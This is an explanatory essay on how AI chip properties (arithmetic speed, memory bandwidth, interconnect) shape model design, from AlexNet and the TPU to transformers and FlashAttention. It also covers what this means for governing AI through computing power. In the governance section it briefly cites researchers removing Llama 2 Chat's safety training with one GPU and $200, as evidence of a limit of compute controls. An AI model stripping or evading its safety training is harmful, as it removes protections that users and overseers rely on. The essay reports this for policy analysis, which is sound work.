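# How AI chips and AI models shape each other, and what this means for governing computing power

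## What an AI chip does, and why governments try to govern computing power

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Most are graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen, and most of those come from the American company NVIDIA. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites estimates that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue and that NVIDIA alone will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. Google, Amazon and other companies also design their own chips.

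Chips and AI models shape each other. Model developers choose designs that run well on the hardware they can get, and chip companies build for the models their customers run. Researchers use the term "hardware lottery" to describe how ideas win partly because they suit the available chips. Since 2022, governments have also influenced this process. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China and defines the limits by chip specifications, so designers now have legal as well as technical reasons to change a specification. How much such a rule achieves depends on how each specification affects a model, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

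### How a neural network becomes matrix multiplication

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), applies a few operations that take little computation, and passes the result to the next layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which also have an attention step that compares each token with the tokens before it. That step consists largely of matrix multiplications too.

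A layer that takes in $D$ numbers per token and puts out $F$ has a matrix of $D \times F$ weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the layer needs $2DF$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part) for one token and $2BDF$ for a batch of $B$ tokens. Over all layers, this is about two FLOP per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion FLOP for every token it reads or writes, plus an amount for attention that grows with the length of the text.

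### Three limits and the roofline rule

Three properties of the hardware determine how long this takes. The first is arithmetic speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). On an NVIDIA chip, most of it comes from tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction instead of handling one element at a time, according to NVIDIA's description of the Blackwell Ultra chip. The second is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and must reach the arithmetic units before they can be multiplied. The third is interconnect, the links that carry intermediate results between chips when a model spans more than one.

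Take a single chip first. It can usually do arithmetic on one set of numbers while it fetches the next, so the time for a task is roughly the longer of the two, the arithmetic or the fetching. Which one is longer depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, which How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter in a 2025 online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines as the FLOP a task performs divided by the bytes it has to move. The attainable speed follows:

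$$\text{attainable FLOP/s} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth})$$

This is the roofline rule, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson formalised in 2009, as ZeroEntropy's *Arithmetic Intensity* notes. It is named after the shape of its graph, in which speed rises in a straight line as intensity grows, then stays flat once it reaches the chip's peak. Engineers call a task memory-bound if it falls on the slope and compute-bound if it falls on the flat part.

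For example, NVIDIA's current chip, Rubin, can reach 4 PFLOP/s (4,000 trillion FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and has 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, according to NVIDIA's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 such chips. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even intensity of about 208 FLOP per byte.

Multiplying a batch of $B$ tokens by a large $D \times F$ weight matrix takes $2BDF$ FLOP. At two bytes per weight, the chip must fetch $2DF$ bytes. The token vectors add little to this when $B$ is small, so the intensity is about $B$ FLOP per byte. With one token in the batch, Rubin can reach 19.2 trillion FLOP/s, about half a percent of its peak. With 100 tokens it reaches 48%. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 208 tokens.

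These are upper bounds. Austin and colleagues say that NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips usually achieve only 80–85% of their claimed peak. The largest number on a specification sheet also often assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA's headline figure of 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin is one example. NVIDIA also lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth in September 2026, a change covered in TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Older descriptions give 22 TB/s, at which the break-even would have been 182.

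The three limits don't improve at the same pace. NVIDIA's own figures for three generations, with dense arithmetic (no skipped zeros) on 8-bit numbers, look like this:

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link to other chips in the rack or server (TB/s) | 8-bit FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 | 3.35 | 0.9 | about 600 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 5 | 8 | 1.8 | 625 |
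| Rubin | 17.5 | 19.2 | 3 | about 910 |

From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic grew almost ninefold, memory bandwidth not quite sixfold and link bandwidth a little over threefold. But 16-bit arithmetic only quadrupled, growing less than memory bandwidth did, so the break-even intensity for 16-bit numbers fell from the 298 that Austin and colleagues calculate for the H100 to 208 for Rubin. Whether chips have become shorter of memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic therefore depends on the number format.

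### Training, prefill and decode

Training a model means adjusting its weights using a very large body of text. Running it (inference) means using the finished weights to answer requests. The main phase of training applies each weight to a huge batch of tokens at once, so intensity is high and each chip's arithmetic speed usually matters most.

Running a language model has two stages that place very different demands on the chip. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the model has to go through all the weights again for every token. Prefill resembles training in that hundreds or thousands of tokens share each fetch of the weights. Decode for a single user is the one-token case described above.

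A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights (140 gigabytes), which fits on one Rubin chip, shows the size of the gap. Reading a 4,000-token prompt takes 560 trillion FLOP, or 0.14 seconds at peak speed, and fetching the weights once takes only 0.007 seconds of that. Writing a 4,000-token answer takes the same number of FLOP for the weight multiplications, but the chip has to fetch the weights 4,000 times. The answer therefore takes at least about 29 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time.

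Operators get around this by decoding for many users together, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. What they can't share is the key-value cache. For each token it has processed, the model stores intermediate results (keys and values) that the attention step needs again for every later token. Without this store the model would have to reprocess the entire text at each step. Its size, for a text of $T$ tokens, is

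$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times T \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* works this out for Llama 2 13B, an openly available model from Meta with 13 billion weights. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 gigabytes of cache, and four such texts take up more memory than the weights do.

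Each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of it for each new token while doing very little arithmetic with it: about one FLOP per byte, whatever the batch size. Attention during decode therefore stays memory-bound however many users there are, and the burden grows with the length of the text, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) also explains. (In prefill, where many tokens of the same text share the reads, the intensity of attention is about half the number of tokens, so arithmetic is normally the limit there as well.)

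The cache and the weights share the chip's memory, so memory capacity and prompt length limit how many conversations an operator can batch. Patel and Singh put the cache of Llama 3 70B, a model of the size in the example, at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of about 128,000. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, which after the weights leaves room for about 110 of the shorter conversations or three of the longer ones. Even 110 is well below the 208 at which arithmetic would take as long as fetching the weights. Still, with 110 users a decode step takes only about twice as long as with one, so the chip produces more than fifty times as much text per second.

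Model designers have responded to this constraint by shrinking the cache. Austin and colleagues calculate that on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, Llama 2 13B could in theory produce at most 964 tokens per second with 240 users, and 4,529 if its cache were a fifth the size. Neither case would fit in those chips' memory. Later Llama models have smaller caches for the same length of text because several attention heads share one set of keys and values.

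Training needs bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Developers now follow the main phase of training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task and a score for each attempt is used to adjust the weights. Writing those attempts is decode, which relies on bandwidth. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that decode took nearly 70% of the total time on average in the reinforcement-learning runs it examined.

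### Splitting a model over many chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, and even a model that fits may run faster on several. How the developer divides the model determines what the chips must send each other. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every matrix, and the chips combine their partial results in every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a run of consecutive layers and passes only the token vectors to the next chip.

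A third method, expert parallelism, is used for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for any one token. Using only a few experts per token saves arithmetic but not memory capacity, since all the experts have to be in memory. It also makes batching harder. If a quarter of the experts handle each token, an average expert sees a quarter of the batch, so the batch has to be four times as large before the experts' arithmetic becomes the limit.

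All of this traffic runs over links that are far slower than memory. A Rubin chip has 3 TB/s to the other chips in its rack and 0.45 TB/s to the network beyond, compared with 19.2 TB/s to its own memory. The roofline rule applies to links too, with link bandwidth replacing memory bandwidth. Austin and colleagues give the example of two chips that each do half of a multiplication and then exchange their partial sums. With the arithmetic speed of a TPU v5e and a link of 45 GB/s in each direction, arithmetic is the limit only if the token vectors are longer than 8,755 numbers. A bigger batch makes no difference, because the work and the traffic both grow with it. So a chip with fast arithmetic and memory can still be a poor choice for a large machine if its links are slow.

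### The argument for governing AI through chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the general case for using chips to govern AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutions. They note that AI's three main technical inputs are data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), and that frontier models need a great deal of compute. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, far faster than chips became cheaper, because developers kept buying more of them. A government that can monitor or influence the use of large amounts of compute can therefore monitor or influence who builds the most capable models.

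Compute is also much easier for a government to control than the other inputs. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Chips are objects. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why this matters:

- Large installations are detectable. An AI supercomputer at the time of the report held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. The report concedes that an owner could put one underground, and that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what runs inside it.
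- Access is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two users can't have the same computing time at once.
- Chips are countable, and each has measurable specifications: operations per second, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of its links.
- Few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the then most advanced production levels, and the machines that print the finest patterns came from a single Dutch company, ASML. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

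The last point is probably a little weaker now in chip design, because Google and Amazon build their own chips at scale. Patel and Singh cite a 70–75% share for NVIDIA, but that covers all accelerators, so it isn't directly comparable with the older figure. On the report's figures, the tightest chokepoint was always ASML, further up the supply chain.

Governments could regulate computing power for three purposes, according to the report: to see what developers are doing (for example, by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs), to influence who gets computing power, and to enforce rules. Enforcement could go as far as requiring chips that are designed not to connect in large numbers or that a regulator can switch off remotely, an idea now known as hardware-enabled mechanisms. The authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they think only an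 extremely high expected harm could justify remote switch-off.

The report acknowledges that governing compute has weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of ability requires, and better chips reduce the price of that compute, so over time any particular ability becomes harder to control by regulating compute. It argues that as long as scaling up remains worthwhile, the most capable models will still need enormous installations that few actors can afford. This seems right for a government that mainly worries about whoever is in the lead. It helps much less if the worry is a fixed ability that is dangerous once models reach it and then gets cheaper every year. The report accepts that other policies, including using frontier compute to build defences, would have to deal with that.

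Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the report appeared. Changing a finished model can take even less compute. The report cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

Buyers can also evade the controls. By early 2024, some were already smuggling chips, buying chips that fell just outside the US rules, or renting chips through the cloud. Over a longer period, the paper predicted that buyers without access to the best chips would learn to use larger numbers of weaker ones, and that China would have a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeded, the US could no longer use the supply chain to limit its access to chips.

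The remaining objections concern how a working system could be misused. Monitoring computation can expose private data and trade secrets, and an authority that decides who may compute has a great deal of power, which companies might capture and governments might abuse. The paper therefore recommends that regulators leave consumer hardware alone. They would give up less than it sounds, since the paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. It also recommends reviewing every threshold and list of controlled products at least once a year, because technical change can make a control too loose or too strict.

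That last piece of advice is in tension with the claim that computing power is "easily measured, reported, and verified". Each specification is easy to measure, but the amount of useful computing a chip delivers is harder to measure because it depends on the task. By the roofline rule, the same Rubin chip runs at half a percent of its peak on one task and near its peak on another. If a rule forced NVIDIA to cut the chip's arithmetic speed by 90% but didn't restrict its memory, prefill in the example above would take ten times as long, and training would slow down about as much. Text would still appear at the same speed for a single user, because memory would still limit the speed of decode, and the same would hold for up to about twenty users at once.

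Governments have written or proposed rules about a chip's speed, the bandwidth of its links, its memory, its location and the total computing power a buyer may accumulate. Chip designers subject to a rule will look for properties it doesn't restrict, and so will the people who build models for the resulting chips. Any of these rules may therefore stop limiting what it was meant to limit once chips and models have changed in response.

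## The matrix-multiply unit and the transformer

Researchers trained neural networks on hardware meant for other purposes long before anyone sold chips for the job. AlexNet did more than any other network to make graphics cards the standard choice. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered it in an image-recognition contest in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a version of AlexNet failed to put the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

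AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights (kernels) across an image to detect the same pattern anywhere. It had 60 million weights, and the team trained it on 1.2 million images in five to six days. The network was too big for one GTX 580, a graphics card with 3 gigabytes of memory, so they used two and put half of each layer's kernels on each card. Exchanging results after every layer would have slowed training, so the cards communicated only at certain layers. Kernels in the third convolutional layer take input from both cards, while those in the second, fourth and fifth take input only from the card they are on.

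The memory of a graphics card therefore helped determine which parts of the network were connected to each other. Even with two cards, the network's size was limited mainly by memory and by how long the team was willing to train it. But the second card did make a larger network possible. The two-card network took slightly less time to train than a one-card network with half as many kernels in each convolutional layer, and its five-guess error was 1.2 percentage points lower.

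Graphics cards (GPUs) were useful for neural networks because drawing an image and running a network both involve doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 cores of ordinary processors (CPUs) to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs (Hooker, 2020, *The Hardware Lottery*).

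### Google's first TPU

Google then designed a chip specifically for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) trace it to a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force Google to double its data centres. Google designed and built the chip in 15 months and had it running in 2015. The chip only ran networks that had already been trained, and Google kept buying GPUs to train them.

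Most of the chip's arithmetic happens in one matrix unit, a grid of 256 × 256 cells that each do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. The grid is a systolic array, meaning that numbers move through it in regular pulses from each cell to its neighbour. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so the array saves energy by reading each number once and using it many times.

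A 2 × 2 array is enough to show how it works. Suppose a layer has the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and has to process two input vectors, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each tick, with the bottom row starting one tick later than the top row. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds whatever arrives from the cell above and passes the sum down.

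| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 + 5 = **23** | – |
| 3 | – | 7 × 2 = 14 | 8 × 3 + 7 = **31** | 6 × 4 + 10 = **34** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 8 × 4 + 14 = **46** |

The bottom row outputs the finished results, (23, 34) for the first vector and (31, 46) for the second. No cell went back to memory for an intermediate sum, and each input was read once and used by two cells. In the full-size array, each input serves 256 cells. *Cloud TPU Codesign* (2019), a set of slides from the Hot Chips chip-design conference, gives the reuse as 128 or 256 times, depending on the size of the array. The design's weakness is that it needs a longer stream of vectors to keep the whole grid busy. With only two vectors, as in this example, half of the cells' ticks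 go unused.

With 65,536 cells each doing two operations per clock cycle, at 700 million cycles a second, the chip peaks at 92 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with an Intel Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU, both in use at Google at the time, on six applications that represented 95% of the company's demand for running neural networks. Weighted by how much Google used each application, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. TPU servers did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as CPU servers and 14 to 16 times as much as GPU servers. Excluding the power used by the host CPUs in the TPU and GPU servers raises these figures to 41 to 83 times and 25 to 29 times.

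Google made these measurements of its own chip, and some of its choices favoured that chip. It ran the K80 without boost mode, which raises the clock speed, because using boost would have meant fewer cards in each server. It also left out NVIDIA's newer Maxwell chips, which lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required. Part of the gain came from using 8-bit whole numbers, which need far less circuitry than the formats GPUs used. Still, choices like these seem unlikely to account for a factor of 15.

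The average conceals large differences between kinds of network:

| Kind of network | Share of TPU use, July 2016 | Speed relative to the CPU (two applications) | Trillion operations per second achieved (peak 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (plain layers of weights) | 61% | 41 and 18.5 | 12.3 and 9.7 |
| Recurrent (reads its input step by step) | 29% | 3.5 and 1.2 | 3.7 and 2.8 |
| Convolutional | 5% | 40.3 and 71 | 86 and 14.1 |

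On one recurrent network, the TPU did no better than the K80. The roofline rule explains most of this. The TPU's memory supplied only 34 gigabytes of weights per second, so each weight fetched had to be used on about 1,350 inputs before arithmetic became the limit. Batches were much smaller because users were waiting for answers. One application had to respond within 7 milliseconds, which limited its batches to about 200, and the recurrent networks ran with batches of 64 and 96. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed on average.

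A larger matrix unit would have made the chip slightly slower. One of the recurrent networks uses matrices of 600 × 600 weights. A 256 × 256 unit covers such a matrix in nine tiles, which take 18 microseconds to load. A 512 × 512 unit needs only four tiles, but each takes four times as long, so loading them takes 32 microseconds, and on average about two thirds of the unit's cells hold no weights from the matrix. Networks therefore run more efficiently on matrix units when their matrices are large and divide evenly into tiles, and when many inputs can pass through the same weights together.

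### Tensor cores

NVIDIA added matrix units to a chip that could still do other kinds of computation. Its V100, released in 2017, contained 640 tensor cores. Each could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Together the tensor cores could reach 125 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, while the V100's ordinary arithmetic units could reach about 31 trillion in the same format.

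A GPU programmer could thus keep using existing software and move only the matrix multiplications to the new units. Small units spread across the chip also waste less capacity than one large grid when matrix sizes don't fit the hardware evenly. But researchers had a strong incentive to use methods that consisted mostly of matrix multiplications, because these got up to four times as much arithmetic from the same chip as other methods did.

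### Why the transformer trains faster than a recurrent network

In 2017 the standard design for language was the recurrent network, usually in a form called the LSTM (long short-term memory). In its simplest version, the network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary $h$, which it updates at each position $t$:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the new token, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and $f$ is a simple function applied to each number. A chip can compute $U x_t$ for every position in advance, but it can't compute $W h_{t-1}$ until it has the summary from the previous position. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in order, however many arithmetic units the chip has.

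The transformer removes this dependence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary and let every position look directly at the others. Each token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Stacking these for all tokens gives three matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the attention step is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

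where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ compares every query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well, the softmax function turns each row of scores into shares that add up to one, and multiplying by $V$ mixes the values in those proportions.

During training the whole text is already available, so the chip can do this for all positions at once. When the model is learning to predict the next token, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity so that each prediction depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The chip can also apply the weight matrices in the rest of each layer to all positions at once.

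Vaswani and colleagues trained their transformer on batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language. If each text were 1,000 tokens long, a recurrent network would have 25 vectors to multiply by $W$ at each of 1,000 steps, while a transformer would have 25,000 vectors in one step. With sentences of 25 tokens, the recurrent network would have 1,000 vectors at each step, which suits the matrix-multiply unit much better. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the length of the text. Long texts also take up more memory, so a chip can process fewer of them side by side, which increases the advantage further.

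This parallelism can require extra arithmetic. For $n$ tokens with vectors of length $d$, attention takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations per layer, and a recurrent layer takes $n d^2$. Attention takes fewer operations when $n$ is smaller than $d$, which was usual in translation. On longer texts, the transformer may do more arithmetic than a recurrent network and still finish sooner.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports training its translation models on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours and the big one 3.5 days. On English-to-German translation, the big model scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. That was more than two points above the best earlier result. The P100 had no tensor cores, so the transformer's first success came from parallel arithmetic and fast matrix software on an ordinary GPU. Tensor cores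 then reduced the training time further.

*Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a set of translation experiments, suggests that the transformer's design was closely tied to large machines. Bigger batches improved translation quality as well as training speed, and the paper advised other researchers to use all their GPUs on one experiment at a time.

The advantage applies to training and to reading prompts, but not to decode, which is sequential for a transformer too.

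### The hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" to describe when an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable computer he designed in 1837. He never completed it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough, and others rediscovered its main ideas a century later.

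Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out backpropagation, the method for adjusting a network's weights, by the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. Neural networks gained wide acceptance about two decades later. Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which handle long sequences of varied instructions well but are poor at large matrix multiplications because they pass data through a narrow channel to memory.

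Specialised machines existed in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of them, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were designed for programs in LISP and Prolog, languages that suited symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules. Chips aimed at neural networks had too few buyers to survive, and general-purpose processors improved so fast that a specialised design soon lost its lead. AI students also had to learn LISP or Prolog, in which neural networks were cumbersome to write, and Hooker thinks this helped keep symbolic AI popular for so long.

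AlexNet supports her account quite well, since it combined decades-old methods with new hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results simply from "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". But labelled collections with millions of pictures had also only recently become available, and the team used some newer techniques, including a simpler neuron that made a small test network learn six times faster. Faster chips were necessary for AlexNet, but it's hard to say how many of the lost years were due to not having them.

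### The case of capsule networks

Hooker's present-day example of a losing idea is capsule networks, which AlexNet co-creator Hinton and two colleagues got working in 2017. A capsule outputs a vector instead of a neuron's single number. The vector is meant to describe part of an object, including its position and orientation. Capsules in one layer "vote" on what the next layer should contain. Each connection requires a small matrix multiplication, whereas a connection in a convolutional network requires one ordinary multiplication.

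Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, describe trying to run capsule networks. Capsule operations worked reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Programs for these chips get their speed from kernels, here meaning short routines that engineers have tuned by hand for common operations, and none fitted capsules. Tools that generate new kernels automatically weren't a reliable substitute. On an ordinary convolution, one result was still eight times slower than the hand-tuned version after an hour of searching. The best practical option was to rearrange the capsule calculation into operations the software already supported, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary.

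This is good evidence that unusual ideas take more effort to try, but weaker evidence about chips, because much of the difficulty was in the software. For capsules, one of the automatic tools took about 17 minutes to find a routine that outperformed a hand-written one, though a full network needs many such routines.

It also doesn't show that a better idea lost. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 capsule designs in 2023 and found problems that no chip would fix. The signal that adjusts the weights shrank so much on its way through the network that many capsules never learned anything. In one set of networks with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active in the fourth layer. The connections between capsules, which were meant to change with each picture's contents, hardly changed. The best capsule network they cite labels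 60% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, the collection AlexNet was trained on, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, had already disputed one of the main advantages people claimed for capsules.

Capsules attracted a great deal of follow-up research despite the computing they required. Hooker could reply that convolutional networks had received years of tuning on hardware that suited them, and that some other version of the capsule idea might work. That is possible, but the same argument could be used to defend any failed idea.

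### Telling a lucky fit from a better idea

A clean test would compare two designs after the same amount of useful arithmetic, so that neither gains from keeping the chip busier. The original transformer results don't quite do this. "Attention Is All You Need" estimates training compute in FLOP by multiplying chip time by an assumed speed, 9.5 trillion FLOP/s for each P100. If a recurrent network leaves half the chip idle, its estimate therefore includes arithmetic that the chip never did.

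The same results do contain a useful comparison, because one of the rivals, ConvS2S, was built from convolutions and also processes all positions at once:

| Model | How it processes positions in training | BLEU, English to German | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | One after another | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | All at once | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (base) | All at once | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |

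ConvS2S slightly outperformed the recurrent system with less than half the training compute, as one would expect if fit with the hardware mattered. The transformer then beat ConvS2S by two points with about a third of the compute. Parallel processing can't explain that second gain, because both designs have it. Attention probably makes distant connections easier to learn, because it links any two positions in a single step, while information in the other designs has to pass through several. The table suggests that the transformer was a better design as well as a good fit for the hardware, but it can't settle the matter, because different teams tuned these systems and the results cover only one translation task.

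The transformer fits this hardware partly by design, not just by luck. Its designers chose their form of attention over an alternative with similar theoretical complexity because it could use "highly optimized matrix multiplication code".

Critics of Hooker's thesis also argue that chips follow demand. Google built the TPU, for example, because of a forecast about voice search. The 2023 Hot Chips keynote, *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*, listed what chip designers should provide for the models then emerging, including more memory and better routing for networks that use only some of their weights at a time. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google DeepMind researchers Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg argue that the methods that improve most with additional computing power eventually win, and that deep learning won fairly by that measure.

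Hooker reasonably replies that demand shapes chips only after a delay. She estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build for models that already have customers. A new idea may not attract customers until it has produced results, and it may need different chips to produce them. The first TPU and the V100 were both designed before the transformer was published, so they followed the demand for earlier networks and happened to suit the transformer. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg accept this part of her case, and describe a loop in which chips favour certain methods, those methods spread, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them.

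Her answer to the point about scaling is less satisfying. She can say that whether a method "scales" depends on the machines that exist, but then almost any success could count as winning the hardware lottery. She concedes that it's hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her claim that chips and software determine how much it costs to try an idea is well supported, but we don't know whether they have kept researchers from finding a better successor to the transformer.

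The claim about cost matters most for rules about chips. When a rule makes some model designs more expensive than others, developers can respond much faster than chipmakers. Even Google's hurried first TPU took 15 months, while testing a new arrangement of AlexNet took less than a week. Model designers have since adapted both the transformer and the recurrent network it competed with in 2017. FlashAttention reorganises the transformer's attention around a chip's memory, and state-space models keep a running summary, as recurrent networks do, but can be trained in parallel.

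## Attention and its rivals rewritten to fit chip memory

The usual way of programming the transformer's attention step once moved far more data than necessary. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, describe what happened on NVIDIA's A100, the chip before the H100. For a text of $N$ tokens, with queries, keys and values of $d$ numbers each, the chip worked in three passes:

- It read $Q$ and $K$ from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), multiplied them and wrote an $N \times N$ table of scores back.
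- It read the scores, applied the softmax and wrote an $N \times N$ table of shares back.
- It read the shares and $V$, multiplied them and wrote the output.

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, $N$ is 1,024 and $d$ is 64. At two bytes per number, writing and reading the two tables moves 8.4 megabytes for each attention head, while $Q$, $K$, $V$ and the output total 0.5 megabytes.

The A100 also has much faster memory on the chip itself, with 192 kilobytes in each of its 108 processing blocks. Dao and colleagues put its bandwidth at about 19 TB/s, compared with 1.5–2.0 TB/s for HBM. But one head's table of scores is about eleven times the size of one block's memory.

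### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention computes the same output without writing the two tables to HBM. It cuts $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into blocks that fit in on-chip memory (tiling). For each pair of blocks, the chip computes the scores, turns them into weights, multiplies these by the values and adds the result to a running output.

The softmax makes this difficult. Each share is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of the exponentials in the whole row, and the chip has only seen part of the row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials, so that the numbers don't become too large to represent, and that score may be in a later block. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum $m$, a running sum $\ell$ and a running weighted total $o$ for each row. When a block with scores $s_i$ and values $v_i$ arrives, the update is

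$$m' = \max(m, \max_i s_i), \quad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_i e^{s_i-m'}, \quad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_i e^{s_i-m'}v_i$$

The factor $e^{m-m'}$ corrects the earlier results if the new block contains a score larger than any before it. For example, a row might have scores 1, 2, 4 and 3, with values 10, 20, 30 and 40. The chip processes two scores and their values at a time.

| Block | $m$ | $\ell$ | $o$ |
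|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1, 2 | 2 | 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 | 0.368 × 10 + 20 = 23.68 |
| Scores 4, 3 | 4 | 0.135 × 1.368 + 1 + 0.368 = 1.553 | 0.135 × 23.68 + 30 + 0.368 × 40 = 47.92 |

Dividing 47.92 by 1.553 gives 30.86, exactly what an ordinary softmax over all four scores would give. (The 2022 program divides after every block, and newer versions divide once at the end, as here.)

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and normally uses the stored tables. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the softmax statistics for each row, and computes the scores again from $Q$ and $K$ when it needs them. This adds arithmetic but saves a trip to memory. For GPT-2 medium on an A100, Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes together:

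| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (relative) | 1 | 1.13 |
| Data moved to and from HBM | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Moving 40.3 gigabytes at 2 TB/s takes at least 20 milliseconds, so memory traffic accounts for at least about half of the standard version's time. Training GPT-2 as a whole was up to three times as fast as with the standard software.

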